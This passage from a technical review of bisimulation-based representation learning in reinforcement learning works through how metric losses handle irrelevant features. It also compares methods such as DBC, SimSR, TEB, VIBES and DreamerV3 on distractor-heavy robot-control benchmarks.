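The metric loss should train the encoder to ignore irrelevant features, because the exact metric puts bisimilar states at distance zero. We can calculate how strongly it does this for different kinds of noise. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the encoder places two states a small distance $\varepsilon$ apart when they differ only in one irrelevant feature.

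| Irrelevant feature | Target distance | Loss from keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, tossed again at each step | 0 | $\varepsilon^2$ |
| Screen, switches with probability 0.1 | $0.79\,\varepsilon$ | $0.043\,\varepsilon^2$ |
| Poster, never changes | $0.99\,\varepsilon$ | $0.0001\,\varepsilon^2$ |

In every case the loss reaches zero only when $\varepsilon$ does, so a perfectly trained encoder drops all three features. But the loss from keeping the poster is 10,000 times smaller than the loss from keeping the coin, and other parts of the training can easily outweigh it. Self-prediction doesn't help remove the poster, because a poster is easy to predict. This fits the earlier maze result, in which a learned bisimulation encoder kept noise that was correlated over time. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* notes that such training doesn't guarantee the coarsest bisimulation.

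A low metric loss doesn't prove the encoder is good, either. In *PAMD*, Roh, Bae and Choi (2026) replaced the fixed formula for the distance between two vectors with a neural network. When they froze the encoder and trained only that network, the loss still fell quickly, even though the representation couldn't change. When they trained a walking robot with this learned distance, its returns dropped sharply.

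Their own method lets the weight of each direction in the vector space vary from pair to pair, but always computes the distance from the difference between the two vectors. With a frozen encoder, its loss stays well above zero, so most of the improvement has to come from the encoder. The method raised the return of a version of DBC from 350 to 524 on a running robot and from 33 to 181 on a hopping one. On the running robot, its return also fell less than that version's when natural video replaced the background. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) also keeps the distance loss, using it to train a second encoder on top of a world model that doesn't reconstruct images.

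### What metric learning adds

Most of these comparisons changed several things at once and reported only returns. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much the metric itself contributes. They compared two baselines, SAC and DeepMDP, with five metric methods: DBC, the version of DBC that keeps its vectors inside a ball, MICo, SimSR, and RAP, which estimates the reward difference differently. They left out the exploration reward and action prediction that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had added to DBC.

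The study covers 370 combinations of task and noise, with 20 tasks in which the agent receives the robot's state as numbers and 14 in which it sees images:

| Tasks | Noise | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with numbers | Independent Gaussian noise at 10 settings, with up to 128 added numbers | 200 |
| 6 with numbers | The same kind of noise, mixed with the state by a random matrix, at 5 strengths | 30 |
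| 14 with images | Plain background, gray or colored photographs, gray or colored videos, independent pixel noise | 84 |
| 14 with images | Photographs or videos that differ between training and testing | 56 |

They also measured directly how well an encoder removes noise. For each observation, they drew others with the same robot state but different noise, and still others at random. If $D_{\text{same}}$ and $D_{\text{random}}$ are the average distances from the original observation to these two groups, the denoising factor is

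$$\frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{random}} + D_{\text{same}}}.$$

In task A, when all eight states are equally common and each encoder has one coordinate per variable it keeps, the lamp encoder scores 1. Adding the screen lowers the score to 0.26, and adding the coin as well lowers it to 0.14. An encoder that keeps only the screen scores 0. The measure can't replace returns, because an encoder that drops all the noise but also some of the useful information still scores 1.

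SimSR had the highest returns and the best denoising on most tasks with numeric observations, and RAP did best on most tasks with image observations. SAC and DeepMDP did well on both kinds of task, and DBC was consistently the worst. Earlier work usually tested agents on gray video backgrounds, but these were barely harder than a plain background, even for SAC. This weakens the earlier evidence that a metric makes an agent robust to video.

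Images with independent pixel noise were the hardest. The network has to find the robot behind the noise, even though such noise is easier in theory because an ideal encoder never has to store it. Mixing the state and the noise with a random matrix also greatly reduced performance as the noise grew stronger, although DeepMDP and SimSR held up relatively well. All the methods generalized poorly from photograph backgrounds to new ones. Their performance fell much more on new colored videos than on new gray ones.

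Most of SimSR's advantage came from two simpler ingredients, self-prediction and normalization. SimSR's returns fell without self-prediction. Normalization keeps the encoder's outputs on a fixed scale and is built into SimSR, so Luo and colleagues added a common form of it, layer normalization, to every method on six of the tasks with numeric observations. The returns below are averages over those six tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

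| Method | Losses besides SAC's own | Without layer normalization | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | Reward, self-prediction | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Metric, reward, self-prediction | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with a ball | Metric, reward, self-prediction | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Metric | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Metric, reward, self-prediction | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Metric, self-prediction | 776 | 772 |

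With layer normalization, DeepMDP matches SimSR without learning any metric. In this study DBC is essentially DeepMDP with a metric loss added, and it does much worse.

Luo and colleagues isolated the metric's effect on denoising by training a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, using data from a SAC agent that had its own encoder. The metric removed some noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not improve denoising further, and adding reward prediction improved it only a little.

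One likely reason is that all five methods compare states under a policy, and the fixed-policy metric is guaranteed to ignore noise only if the policy ignores it too. The stored data also come from older policies, so the sampled rewards may not match those the current policy would receive. All the results are for simulated robots trained with SAC, and may not carry over to other settings.

### A reward prediction that never settles

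Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address collapse in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*. Their method, TEB, replaces the observed reward difference with the difference between two random draws from a learned reward predictor. The predictor outputs a Gaussian distribution whose spread can't fall below a set minimum, so the expected difference stays positive even where every reward is zero.

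This prevents the target distances from vanishing, but it does so even for equivalent states, because two independent draws with standard deviation $\sigma$ differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about 0.11 if $\sigma = 0.1$. In task A, the target therefore also separates states that differ only in the screen, which works against minimality. The predictor's average is more informative. The predictor learns to predict the rewards over several future steps, so once the agent has found a reward, its average predictions begin to distinguish the states that lead to that reward.

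TEB also uses the metric to explore. A state's potential $\Phi$ is its distance from an average of recent experience, and moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If the potential is fixed, these bonuses nearly cancel over a sequence of steps, and every optimal action value in $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$ times the weight of the bonus, so the best action stays the same.

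On six image-based robot-arm tasks with rare rewards, TEB learned faster and succeeded more often than the other methods. Its success rates reached 98.4% on pushing an object back and 87.9% on pulling one with a stick. Predicted rewards worked better than observed rewards on most of the tasks where Liang and colleagues compared them. In mazes without rewards, TEB covered 87% of one map in 100,000 steps, compared with 71% for the best alternative, but the two were almost equal in the maze with a bottleneck. The maze agent received its position directly, so the maze results test the bonus but not the encoder. The robot-arm images contain visual distractions, but the experiments compare exploration methods and don't separate independent noise from exogenous noise.

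### Two sufficiency terms and a narrow channel

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, give up distances altogether. Their method, VIBES, trains the encoder to be sufficient and relies on limited capacity to make it compact. If $z_t$ is the encoder's output at step $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to the step before, training maximizes the expected sum over time of

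$$\log \frac{\hat p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{\hat p^*(z_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})} \;+\; \log \hat p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The first term compares two predictions of the encoder's next output. The prediction in the numerator uses only the current output and the action, while the one in the denominator comes from a network called the adversary, which uses the whole history. If the adversary predicts better, the encoder has dropped information that helps predict its future outputs. The second term measures whether the encoder's output is sufficient to predict the reward.

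The three-cell encoder described earlier for task A reports "on", "off, 0" or "off, 1", so it drops the screen only when the lamp is on. When the agent flips a lit lamp, the encoder's current output leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its next one. Adding the history, which includes the screen, reduces the uncertainty to 0.469 bits, so the adversary has an advantage of 0.531 bits. The encoder can remove this advantage by always keeping the screen or by never keeping it. Both solutions get a perfect score, but only the second is minimal.

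Freed and colleagues prove that the gap between the objective and its maximum equals the information the encoder is missing plus the prediction models' errors. If some encoder misses no information, the best solutions are bisimulations on histories. They also state that maximizing the objective doesn't make the encoder discard distractors, because an encoder that preserves the whole history is also sufficient.

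The encoder compresses its input because each output vector has length 1 and the encoder adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which limits how much information the vector can carry. The limit has no effect in a problem as small as task A, where even a two-dimensional output could keep all eight states separate. Eight points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 are 0.77 apart, or 77 standard deviations. A detailed video contains far more information, so the limit can force the encoder to discard some of it. The theory doesn't cover this step, so the evidence for it is experimental.

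The main test was the Distracting Control Suite, in which natural videos play behind a simulated robot while its color changes and the camera moves. Two robot-arm tasks used photographs of real rooms, which stayed fixed during each episode. All these distractions are exogenous, and none of the tests added independent noise. The table gives average returns, including those of HRSSM, another bisimulation-based method, and DreamerV3, a leading world model that learns by reconstructing images.

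| Method | Distracting Control Suite, 6 tasks | Lift a cube | Turn a faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 509 | 365 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 284 | 278 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction | 417 | – | – |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 607 | 851 |
| DBC | 68 | – | – |

VIBES had its clearest advantage in a task where an arm has to reach a randomly placed target, scoring 930 against 598 for the best competing method. The agent can't move the target, but the reward depends on it, like the screen in task B. Freed and colleagues suggest that many other methods represent mainly what the agent's actions affect. The VIBES encoder also placed situations close together if they differed only by a rotation of both arm and target, a merge that bisimulation allows.

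The adversary matters most when the images don't fully reveal the state. Without it, the first term penalizes any unpredictable feature, including useful ones. Comparing the prediction with the adversary's removes the uncertainty that no predictor could avoid. Two of the six runs without the adversary never learned the faucet task.

### Where reconstruction still works

DreamerV3's results depend heavily on the kind of background. With moving videos, colors and cameras, it scored less than half as high as VIBES. With fixed photographs, it scored slightly higher than VIBES on both tasks, although the differences weren't statistically significant. The photographs came from a pool of 88 rooms, and identifying the room takes only about 6.5 bits. A model that reconstructs images can easily store that much, but a video keeps adding details to reconstruct.

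DreamerV3 does need a large network. The model in the table has 10.5 million parameters, compared with 3.3 million for VIBES, and a DreamerV3 model with 0.7 million scored only 105 on the faucet task. Freed and colleagues also checked which images had similar encodings. On the cube task, 41% of an image's nearest neighbors in DreamerV3's representation showed the same room, compared with 8% for VIBES. The figure would be about 1% for an encoder that ignored the background, so VIBES still retained some background information.

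The results on moving backgrounds also vary by task. When Freed and colleagues replaced their objective with image reconstruction and kept the rest of the network the same, the average return fell from 701 to 417. But the return hardly changed on the running robot and rose from 574 to 639 on the walking robot. They don't have an explanation for this.

Image reconstruction has an advantage when the task may change. VIBES discards whatever doesn't affect its one reward, so a new reward can mean retraining the encoder. DreamerV4, a successor to DreamerV3, instead learns from unlabeled video before it has a task, which requires a much bigger model and far more data.
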